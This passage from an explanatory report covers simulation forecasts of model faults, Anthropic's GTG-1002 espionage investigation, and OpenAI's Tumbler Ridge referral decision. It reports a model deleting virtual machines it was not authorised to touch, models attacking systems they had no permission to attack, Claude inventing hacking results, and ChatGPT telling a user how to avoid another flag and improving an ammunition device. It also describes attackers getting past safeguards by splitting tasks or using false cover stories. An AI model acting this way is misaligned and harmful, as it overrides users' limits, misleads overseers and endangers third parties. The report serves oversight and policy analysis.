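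To make the results realistic, the researchers gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the same task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% means the judge did no better than chance.

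That result is better evidence than a low rate of evaluation awareness, because the judge compared the two endings directly and had been good at spotting the cruder simulations. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed patterns typical of its own output. As a further check, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and found roughly the same rates of misbehavior as in the real work.

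### The forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has published results from the method in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called an early version of the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. For example, OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from conversations was causing the method to flag fabricated facts where there were none.

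OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, was its first system card after the paper. It covers simulated conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. OpenAI compared simulated replies from Sol and GPT-5.5, so that flaws in the simulation would affect both sets. It predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. A search for new kinds of misalignment found none.

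Some of the smaller changes that OpenAI reported may be due to chance. It counted a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many faults at once. If a company tested 20 faults this way and none had changed, it would expect to report about two changes.

The more serious problem is that OpenAI had not checked its GPT-5.5 forecasts. It had changed the simulation so much since April that it could no longer compare the forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to make such checks a priority. The main advantage of a forecast is that people can check it, and OpenAI could make this possible by running the old measurements alongside the new ones until it has checked each forecast.

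The simulation of employees' coding work gave a clearer warning. Sol more often did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, which OpenAI rates as severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. In one case from real use inside the company, an employee authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive cleanup on those. Monitoring of employees' real work with Sol confirmed the warning, finding an increase of similar size. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using an early version of Sol, so the simulation wasn't purely a forecast.

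OpenAI released Sol anyway, on the grounds that the behavior was still rare, and advised users to supervise it on long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* drew attention to the finding. OpenAI says these simulations have informed its release decisions, but it hasn't described a release it delayed or changed because of a simulation.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that on 54,218 coding tasks, judges flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for behavior of severity 3 or above. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

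Evaluation awareness might explain some of the improvement. Astra's reasoning contained signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. So the simulation may have been less convincing to Astra than the ChatGPT replays were to GPT-5.2. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes the improvement more credible, but a model could still suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

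The judges also depend on the model's written reasoning. In the ChatGPT study, a reply counted as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicated that the information was false. If a new model fabricated facts just as often but its reasoning no longer indicated this, it would appear to have improved. This is a concern for Astra because OpenAI found its reasoning substantially less useful for detecting misbehavior than that of earlier models.

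OpenAI replies that highly destructive actions are mostly visible without the reasoning, since a monitor can detect that a file was deleted. The concern is therefore greater for subtle deception than for the most serious flags. Astra also had fewer minor flags, on 13.6% of tasks compared with 19.5% for Sol. Some of these flags involved deception or concealed uncertainty, so that part of the improvement is harder to trust.

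### What outsiders can do with WildChat

All these results come from private conversations, so outside researchers can't repeat them. They do have WildChat, the public collection that the outside groups used to try out their questions for Clio. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 between older ChatGPT models and people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

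Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the resulting fault rates with the models' real rates. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have more of a given fault. The private data was clearly better, but an outsider with only WildChat could still learn roughly which faults were common.

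Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, studied the same data in more detail. When given WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although nobody in 2023 had talked to a model with that fault. WildChat was a much worse guide to faults involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about a tool's output. About two thirds of the WildChat sample contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People who know that researchers will publish their chats may also avoid the private subjects on which a chatbot can do most harm.

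Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the judges, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But for concealed uncertainty, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled.

WildChat also allows comparisons between companies, which can't share their users' conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat messages, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates difficult test conversations, the two rankings of the models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's scores may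 mostly reflect ordinary faults.

They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Using another judge, o3, hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. An outside group could choose a different judge, but it couldn't check whether WildChat still predicts real use. That requires comparing the predictions with the private rates, and only OpenAI has published such a comparison.

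### Faults that a replay will miss

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a random sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no cases. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would occur about once a day on a service with 10 million conversations a day, but about 90% of random samples of a million conversations would not include it.

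A search can easily miss a single odd reply, so finding a new kind of fault takes more than one case. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would detect any new fault that appeared at least ten times. With 700,000 real conversations, they could rule out new faults more common than about 1 in 35,000, but only if that assumption was correct.

Researchers could look for rarer faults by replaying more of the conversations in which those faults are likely. Suppose 1% of conversations concern weapons, and a new model gives dangerous help in 1 in 10,000 of those, or one in a million overall. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would probably contain no cases. If all 200,000 concerned weapons, researchers could expect about 20 cases, and could multiply the rate they found by 1% to estimate the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future work.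 Researchers would need to know which conversations are risky, so it is less useful for faults that nobody expects.

Sampling more conversations doesn't help if people have never used the old model for the task in question. For example, when OpenAI simulated employees' coding work with GPT-5.6 Sol, judges flagged the model for serious misbehavior in 0.135% of tasks. OpenAI also gave Sol extremely hard hacking problems, without the safeguards it has in public use, and placed other systems nearby that it had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of attempts. Employees doing ordinary programming rarely put a model in that position. OpenAI built this test only after its models, while working on similar problems, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

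## GTG-1002: tracing an espionage campaign through account activity

Replaying ordinary conversations reveals little about people trying to hide what they are doing. To find them, developers employ investigators whose methods come largely from computer security. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such investigation, into a group the company named GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group," Anthropic's label for people it has observed abusing AI.

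The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but has not published an exact number. Some news coverage counted attempts as successes. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, began by describing at least 30 breaches.

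### Ten days in September

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defenses. They had also divided each attack into small technical tasks. Anthropic says this deception let the attackers launch the campaign before their sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic hasn't said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

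Over the next ten days, investigators worked out how far the campaign extended. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organizations and shared information with the authorities. Banning accounts one by one warns the attackers while investigators are still looking for the rest, but waiting would have let the intrusions continue. Anthropic published its account on November 13, about two months after investigators first became suspicious.

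Anthropic attributes 80% to 90% of the tactical work to Claude, including looking for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The company contrasts this with an extortion case from its August 2025 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, in which people directed the operation much more closely.

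In Anthropic's public summary, the figure becomes 80% to 90% of "the campaign," a broader claim. The estimate appears to leave out the software that organized the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had to build this software first and that it was the hardest part. He thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

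### From requests to accounts, and from accounts to groups

A network administrator and an attacker might both ask Claude which services are running on a server. Anthropic says that each task in the campaign looked legitimate on its own. A classifier that assessed one request at a time would therefore have either missed the attack or flagged many honest administrators.

An analyst who looks at a whole account can also see how fast the requests arrive, how much data goes in and what the account did last week. If several accounts connect through the same server, the analyst can study them together. An invented example shows how this helps. Suppose that attackers hold 1 in 100,000 accounts, and that three signs are more common among their accounts than among others. Sending several requests a second is 20 times as common, feeding in far more data than comes out as text is 50 times as common,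 and sharing a server with a banned hacker is 100 times as common. If the signs are independent, the odds that an account with all three belongs to an attacker are

(1/100,000) × 20 × 50 × 100 = 1,

which means a 50% chance. With only the strongest sign, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000. In practice the signs overlap, since automated programs tend to send many requests and a lot of data, so the combined evidence would be somewhat weaker than this.

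The table lists evidence that Anthropic described in its report or to CyberScoop. The last column adds other possible explanations.

| Evidence | What Anthropic inferred | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of requests at the peak, often several a second | Software was running the operation | A company's ordinary automated programming |
| Much more data going in than text coming out | Claude was analyzing stolen information | Someone summarizing long documents |
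| Work mostly from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., none at weekends and apparently none on a Chinese holiday | The operators were probably office workers with links to China | A private firm with the same hours, or a deliberate imitation |
| Infrastructure and behavior that overlapped with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups | The same state was probably involved | Another group that used the same services or copied the methods |
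| Targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security | The purpose was state espionage | Criminals who hoped to sell the data |

For the first item, Anthropic's summary initially claimed thousands of requests *per second*, which the company corrected the next day. Several requests a second is still faster than anyone can type, so the correction doesn't undermine the evidence that the activity was automated.

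Linking accounts also exposes people who divide their work among several accounts to stay under a limit. If a system flags any account that sends more than 1,000 requests an hour, it will miss ten accounts that each send 900. Anthropic's newest threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes one man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce invented political news. Shared servers and login patterns can connect such accounts even when their conversations have too little in common for Clio to group them.

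Many people can also share a single account. Anthropic investigated one that had been used to write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The account was a relay through which a reseller sold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had worked on the application for about an hour. An analyst who treated the account as one person would have attributed all the customers' messages to a single researcher.

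Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media in spring 2026 used API keys, the codes that give software access to Claude, stolen from other customers. His requests were mixed with theirs. If Anthropic had judged each key by its worst requests, it could have mistaken those customers for the attacker.

### What the investigators added

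During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work. A count of successful intrusions based on Claude's own reports would therefore have been too high. Anthropic says its investigators validated the successful intrusions, but it doesn't explain how.

The investigators also had to identify the organizations under attack and decide whom to tell. A classifier can score a request as probable hacking, but it can't establish that a particular company has lost data or find the right person there to warn. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyze the enormous amount of data the investigation produced, so the investigators did not read all of it themselves.

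The attribution is the most disputed part of Anthropic's investigation. Anthropic says with "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had further evidence it could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use a closely watched American model when it could use a private one. She suggested that the attackers might have wanted publicity. In September 2026, Anthropic referred to the campaign as "suspected state-sponsored." It uses the same phrase for other groups, so this may only be its usual wording. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to confirm or reject the attribution.

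### The missing technical evidence

Security investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, but Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. These indicators are traces such as the internet addresses of the attackers' computers or the signatures of their tools. As Toby Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, other organizations can search their own records for these traces and discover that the same attackers have reached them.

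Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that there was "nothing in the report" that defenders could act on. He added that the techniques were standard and that existing tools could already detect them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value." BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to its article in the AI Incident Database. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said nobody knew which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often people had to intervene.

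Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, and did not want to release them publicly. Private sharing could help many defenders, but it doesn't let an independent researcher check the story. Some delay can be reasonable. SC Media points out that victims may need to finish their own investigations before they speak, and that governments coordinate before they blame another state.

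Beaumont's two complaints partly conflict. If the attackers used common tools that defenders can already detect, signatures of those tools would have added little. The addresses of the attackers' computers would still have been useful, at least until the attackers switched to new ones.

Anthropic disclosed more in September 2026, when it published indicators for many of its new cases, including internet addresses, domain names and social media accounts. It published none for GTG-1002, which it mentioned only as a precedent. In one of the new cases, Anthropic says a Russian espionage group attacked hotel guests through their Wi-Fi. Microsoft had independently described the same method in July, whereas the GTG-1002 report lacked such corroboration. The Russian group also had AI agents rebuild its malicious software whenever a security product detected it, so published signatures may become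 outdated faster.

### What threat teams found in 2026

Anthropic released the report on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, political influence, weapons and biology. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local computers with a local AI model, so it kept working after Anthropic banned his account.

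A Chinese app studio used Claude to write messages as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. In two weeks, at least 25,000 real users talked to these characters, which the studio advertised as human. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Anthropic says nobody could have recognized the fraud from a single exchange. The studio used other companies' models for pictures and for suggesting replies to its paid human workers, so no single AI developer had a complete record of the operation.

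OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes cases of romance scams and covert influence operations. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes one operation in which OpenAI matched a batch of comments written by a ChatGPT account to posts from six accounts on X. OpenAI could therefore see both the drafts in the chat log and how the operators had used them in public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which accompanied the report, notes that such activity seldom stays on one platform.

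Developers therefore depend partly on one another. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about people who had returned to ChatGPT despite an earlier ban. In December 2025, Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's frontier red team, had told a House subcommittee that companies need quick, confidential ways to share such information with the government and each other, Axios reported.

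Investigators can also follow up on requests that the safeguards have already blocked. In May 2026, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described the work as civilian, but it was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide what its users wrote, and its developers had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

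### How findings return to the model

After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and began developing an early-warning system for automated attacks. More recently, it introduced classifiers for weapons development after it found people in several countries using Claude to write weapons software. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) similarly says that each operation the company disrupts helps it refine its defenses.

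Some findings concern Claude's own behavior. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report on potential protesters but complied when the user rephrased the request. It then helped produce guidance that named ten private citizens to be controlled. In a related case, it complied over many sessions. Anthropic says it is using these cases to develop new safeguards and train its models. In another case, Claude refused nine of an Iranian hacker's ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once he broke the work into smaller pieces.

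Anthropic has published little evidence of how much these changes help. In one case, a researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu worked only with Claude's weakest models, which Anthropic attributes to the classifiers on the stronger ones. In another, staff of the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills. They moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Both cases suggest that better safeguards divert determined users more often than they stop them.

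Classifiers also can't settle cases that depend on who is asking. The same work on toxins can lead to a painkiller or a poison, and Anthropic concluded that no classifier can allow all the benefits and prevent all the harm. The company wants to offer its most powerful biological capabilities only to users it has verified.

### The operations nobody caught

Anthropic warns that its published cases "aren't typical misuse," because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Even a complete list would include only the operations Anthropic had caught, so it would not show what share of all operations those were.

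The operations that developers catch probably also differ from the ones they miss. GTG-1002 was detected through its sustained activity, which a slower group might have avoided. Several Iranian propagandists hid their location but told Claude where they worked. People who are more careful, or who run an open-weight model on their own machines, are less likely to appear in a threat report. This also affects the trends that developers describe. Anthropic reports that attackers are letting AI do more of the work, which is plausible, but automated attacks also produce more traffic and may just be easier to detect.

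Outside tips give a rough idea of what a developer misses. Anthropic attributes the discovery of two of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report to tips: the one in Kenya, and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that investigators at All Eyes on Wagner had noticed. Anthropic's own systems had apparently found neither. These figures can't be used to calculate a miss rate because they exclude operations that nobody noticed.

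A developer could get a better estimate by recording every credible tip, including those about accounts it had already banned. If outsiders independently identified 20 operations and the developer already knew about 12 of them, its estimated recall for operations of that kind would be about 60%. The true figure would probably be lower, because noisy operations are easier for both outsiders and the developer to find.

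## The Tumbler Ridge account: a flag, a review and no call to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automatic system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. Employees reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

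OpenAI was looking for people like Van Rootselaar, and its staff read what she wrote. Her case therefore differs from those of the many users in crisis whom OpenAI had overlooked in early 2025 because it wasn't looking for them.

### Who says what about June 2025

OpenAI confirmed the basic facts ten days after the shooting. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the company said it had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities." It considered referring the case to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, but decided it did not meet its threshold for referral. Employees contacted the RCMP after learning of the shooting.

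On February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave more detail in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After the automatic flag, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. They did not identify "credible and imminent planning" from what they could see at the time. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, and then told the police.

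The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported a debate inside the company. 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the *Journal*'s article, says that over several days Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to act. Some thought her messages might point to real violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

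British Columbia makes broader claims in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on September 21, 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police, that OpenAI deactivated the account without permanently blocking its owner, and that a warning to the police could have prevented the shooting. The complaint cites both whistleblowers and the *Journal*'s reporting, so it is not fully independent confirmation of that reporting. More than 30 victims' families and survivors have brought their own suits.

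### The rule and how it changed

In June 2025, OpenAI's policy was to refer a user to the police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." A risk is credible if the person seems to intend the harm and could carry it out, and imminent if they might do so soon. The policy would cover a man who writes that he will attack a named school on Friday with a gun he owns. It would not clearly cover someone who spends days describing shootings without mentioning a place or a date, even if that person is just as dangerous.

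Van Rootselaar attacked more than seven months after OpenAI banned her. The danger in June was probably not imminent in the ordinary sense of the word, even if she already intended to kill someone. The leaders who decided against a referral may therefore have applied the rule correctly, in which case the rule was at fault. They may also have misjudged how serious she was.

By February 2026, OpenAI had changed its criteria for referring accounts to police. O'Leary wrote that they were now "more flexible," because a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts had also begun helping with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol, "we would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement" if OpenAI discovered it today.

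OpenAI now requires less evidence of a plan, but the risk must still be both credible and imminent. It's hard to see how messages written more than seven months before an attack would meet that standard, unless reviewers now interpret "imminent" loosely. The people who concluded that they would also knew what Van Rootselaar had done. OpenAI could test the conclusion by removing identifying details from her June conversations, mixing them with similar ones from users who never hurt anyone, and having reviewers who don't recognize the case apply the new rule to all of them. If they referred her but also half of the others, catching her would have meant reporting many people who never hurt anyone.

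O'Leary dated the change to "several months ago." *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date. The date matters because, if OpenAI loosened its rule before the shooting, it could have re-examined the accounts it had banned but not reported under the old rule. Her letter mentions no such review. Van Rootselaar's would have been an obvious case to reopen, since a dozen people had reportedly debated it.

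### How a case moves from a flag to the police

OpenAI described its process in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Automated systems search for signs of violence. When they flag something, trained staff read it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or ask for a closer review. In a small number of serious cases, staff investigate in depth and assess the risk using structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

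The process may have been somewhat different in June 2025, but Van Rootselaar's case fits these stages roughly as follows.

| Stage | Possible results | Van Rootselaar's case |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection | No flag, or a flag for review | The system flagged the first account |
| Review by trained staff | Dismissal, a ban or a closer review | Staff found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account |
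| In-depth investigation | A judgment of how dangerous the user is | About a dozen employees reportedly disagreed |
| Decision on referral | A call to the police, or none | OpenAI made no call |
| Search for the user's other accounts | Further bans | OpenAI found the second account only after the shooting |

Staff can ban a user for what is already in the conversation, but to decide whether to refer the user to the police, they have to predict what the user will do. A user who asks for help with a violent threat as a joke may deserve a ban without being dangerous.

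### Where the process failed

Detection worked on Van Rootselaar's first account. According to the *Journal*, the case reached people who took it seriously, so a shortage of reviewers doesn't explain the outcome. Any failures were in judging the danger, deciding whom to tell and recognizing her when she returned.

The reviewers had only part of the evidence. 444 reports that local police had been to her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) describes posts elsewhere online about psychotic breaks and her interest in mass shooters. In October 2026, the FBI filed a complaint accusing a man in Washington State of conspiring with her to commit murder. The complaint alleges that the two spent months discussing tactics, locations and weapons on the messaging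 service Discord, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (2026).

Discord may therefore have held the details that OpenAI's rule required. It gave the chats to the FBI after receiving subpoenas and search warrants. The published allegations don't make clear whether the two were already planning the attack in June 2025. If they weren't, even a reviewer with access to both services would have found no plan then.

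The ban did little to protect anyone. It showed Van Rootselaar that OpenAI had noticed her, but OpenAI did not alert the police. After the ban, OpenAI could also no longer monitor her through that account. A ban alone works better against someone who needs the service to do harm, such as a fraudster who writes emails with it, than against someone who could buy or borrow a gun without a chatbot.

The public learned more about the second account on September 24, when *Mother Jones* published an investigation by Mark Follman. He had reviewed "significant portions" of both accounts, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*. They contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and graphic images. ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage, but it also advised her how to avoid another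 flag. On the day of the attack, she asked it about the timing of school shootings.

Follman also reports that she told ChatGPT what had happened to her first account. A classifier could look for users who mention an earlier ban for violence. It would also flag some people who were only complaining about an unfair decision, but they are a much smaller group than everyone who writes about guns.

Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, but the company declined to answer his questions. Either the automatic detection that worked in June missed the second account, or it flagged the account and reviewers dismissed the flag or treated a banned user as a new one. OpenAI already had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, and O'Leary promised to strengthen it. But she didn't explain what eventually connected the two accounts, so outsiders can't judge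 whether OpenAI could have connected them sooner.

*Mother Jones* published a second report on November 19. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), ChatGPT praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar made with a 3D printer and later gave her advice on improving it. OpenAI did not immediately comment. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI also needed to find a fault in its model.

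### The case for calling the police sooner

People who favor a lower threshold argue that a needless police visit may frighten a family, but a missed attacker can kill eight people. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, compared a company that sees users discussing violence with a person who overhears such a conversation and calls 911.

The police can also learn things that OpenAI can't. An officer who received a report about Van Rootselaar could have found out about the earlier visits to her home and the removal of the guns. Without a report, the police have little reason to ask for a user's conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists only 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026.

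In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante argues for enforceable legal duties. The Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic published her post, but her views are not necessarily the clinic's. She points out that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals must report patients who seem seriously dangerous, but AI companies set their own reporting thresholds and face no penalty for failing to meet them. She thinks this arrangement will continue to favor inaction.

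The comparison with banks supports only a limited duty, because Canadian banks send these reports to a financial intelligence agency, whose analysts decide what to pass on to the police. A similar body for threats could check a company's report against police records before the police visited anyone. According to Giansante, Canadian officials and Altman reportedly discussed a similar arrangement, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged ChatGPT conversations.

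It's uncertain whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have saved anyone. Eby said the shooting "could have been prevented." The police might have removed the guns again, or spoken to Van Rootselaar, found no crime and left. Earlier visits had not prevented the attack. But a referral would have given them a chance to act, and even a low probability of preventing eight deaths can justify a phone call.

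### How many mistaken referrals a lower threshold produces

A lower threshold would apply to everyone who writes similar things, and far more of them are harmless than dangerous. Suppose that in one year 10,000 accounts reach an in-depth investigation, and that 20 of their owners will attack someone unless the police intervene. All the figures here are invented. Under a strict rule, the company refers half of the 20 attackers and 1% of the other 9,980 people to the police. The table compares this rule with two looser ones.

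| Rule | Attackers referred, out of 20 | Other people referred | Share of referrals that are mistaken | Extra mistaken referrals for each extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: refers 50% of attackers and 1% of others | 10 | 100 | 91% | – |
| Looser: refers 80% and 10% | 16 | 998 | 98.4% | 150 |
| Loosest: refers 95% and 30% | 19 | 2,994 | 99.4% | 665 |

Even the strict rule refers ten people by mistake for every attacker it finds. The looser rule finds six more attackers but refers about 900 more people by mistake. The loosest finds only three more attackers and mistakenly refers nearly 2,000 more people. Each time the threshold is lowered, the gain in safety shrinks and the added intrusion grows, because the stricter rules have already found the attackers who left the clearest evidence.

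How bad this is depends on what a referral leads to. If armed officers visit all 1,014 people referred under the looser rule, nearly a thousand people who aren't attackers will be frightened, and some could get hurt. If an analyst checks police records first, most will never know they were referred. Suppose the attackers are 20 times as likely as the others to have had a previous visit in which police removed guns. A referred person with such a record would then have about a 24% chance of being an attacker, compared with 1.6% for everyone referred, and officers could concentrate on that group.

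Lowering the threshold this way requires OpenAI to give the police private conversations from nearly a thousand people who would never have hurt anyone. Some of them may still need help or may have made criminal threats, so these referrals are not necessarily all mistakes. But a developer that lowers its threshold has to decide what the police may do with the records of people who turn out to be harmless.

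### The case against a lower threshold

OpenAI made some of these arguments itself after the shooting. It told a Canadian radio station that it avoids over-enforcement because unannounced police visits can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. These concerns apply to every user who might be mistaken for someone like Van Rootselaar, but they don't show that OpenAI was right not to refer her to the police.

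Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes making companies report more of what users privately write. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he warns that this would undermine privacy and encourage more corporate surveillance. The same duty could presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He accepts that, in hindsight, reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than just banning her. He thinks OpenAI should be judged on whether its process was sound and whether it followed it.

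Geist instead wants companies to publish their standards for escalating a case, along with annual totals of their disclosures to governments and police. If the standards prove too strict, he says, the government should develop uniform ones. His proposal would let the public debate a threshold before a tragedy occurs. It would not by itself require a company to report anyone, and Giansante considers that requirement essential.

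Both want clear standards that companies don't set on their own. They disagree mainly about whether the law should punish a company for failing to report a user. A company that faces a large fine for missing an attacker, but no penalty for reporting a harmless person, has a strong incentive to report too many people.

Heidi Tworek, a professor at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that social media companies have no general duty to report harmful content because of concerns about over-reporting and the policing of vulnerable groups. People often write that they are going to kill someone without meaning it. Writers, people with violent intrusive thoughts, and victims imagining revenge on an abuser also discuss violence in detail.

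Some of them may stop asking for help if they think the police could read their words. OpenAI has said it doesn't refer self-harm cases, but a user who is both suicidal and angry may not know which rule applies. Those planning an attack may become more careful or move to an open-weight model. A lower threshold could then produce fewer useful reports than the table suggests, because the people it was meant to find would write less. Nobody has published an estimate of the size of this effect.

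### What Canada demanded

The AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on February 24. The company also met the ministers of justice, public safety and culture there. The ministers said afterward that they were disappointed and expected "concrete actions." Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly.

O'Leary's letter came two days later. At the ministers' request, OpenAI promised direct points of contact with Canadian police so that referrals would arrive quickly. It also promised to review the thresholds its automatic systems use for violence. New thresholds may help with other cases, but the system had already flagged Van Rootselaar's first account. Solomon replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.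 Eby called the changes "cold comfort" and asked for a national minimum threshold for reporting, with consequences for companies that ignored it.

On June 10, the federal government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose duties on social media and chatbot companies. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being. This could help someone who is frightened by their own thoughts, but someone determined to carry out an attack could close the window without anyone else finding out.

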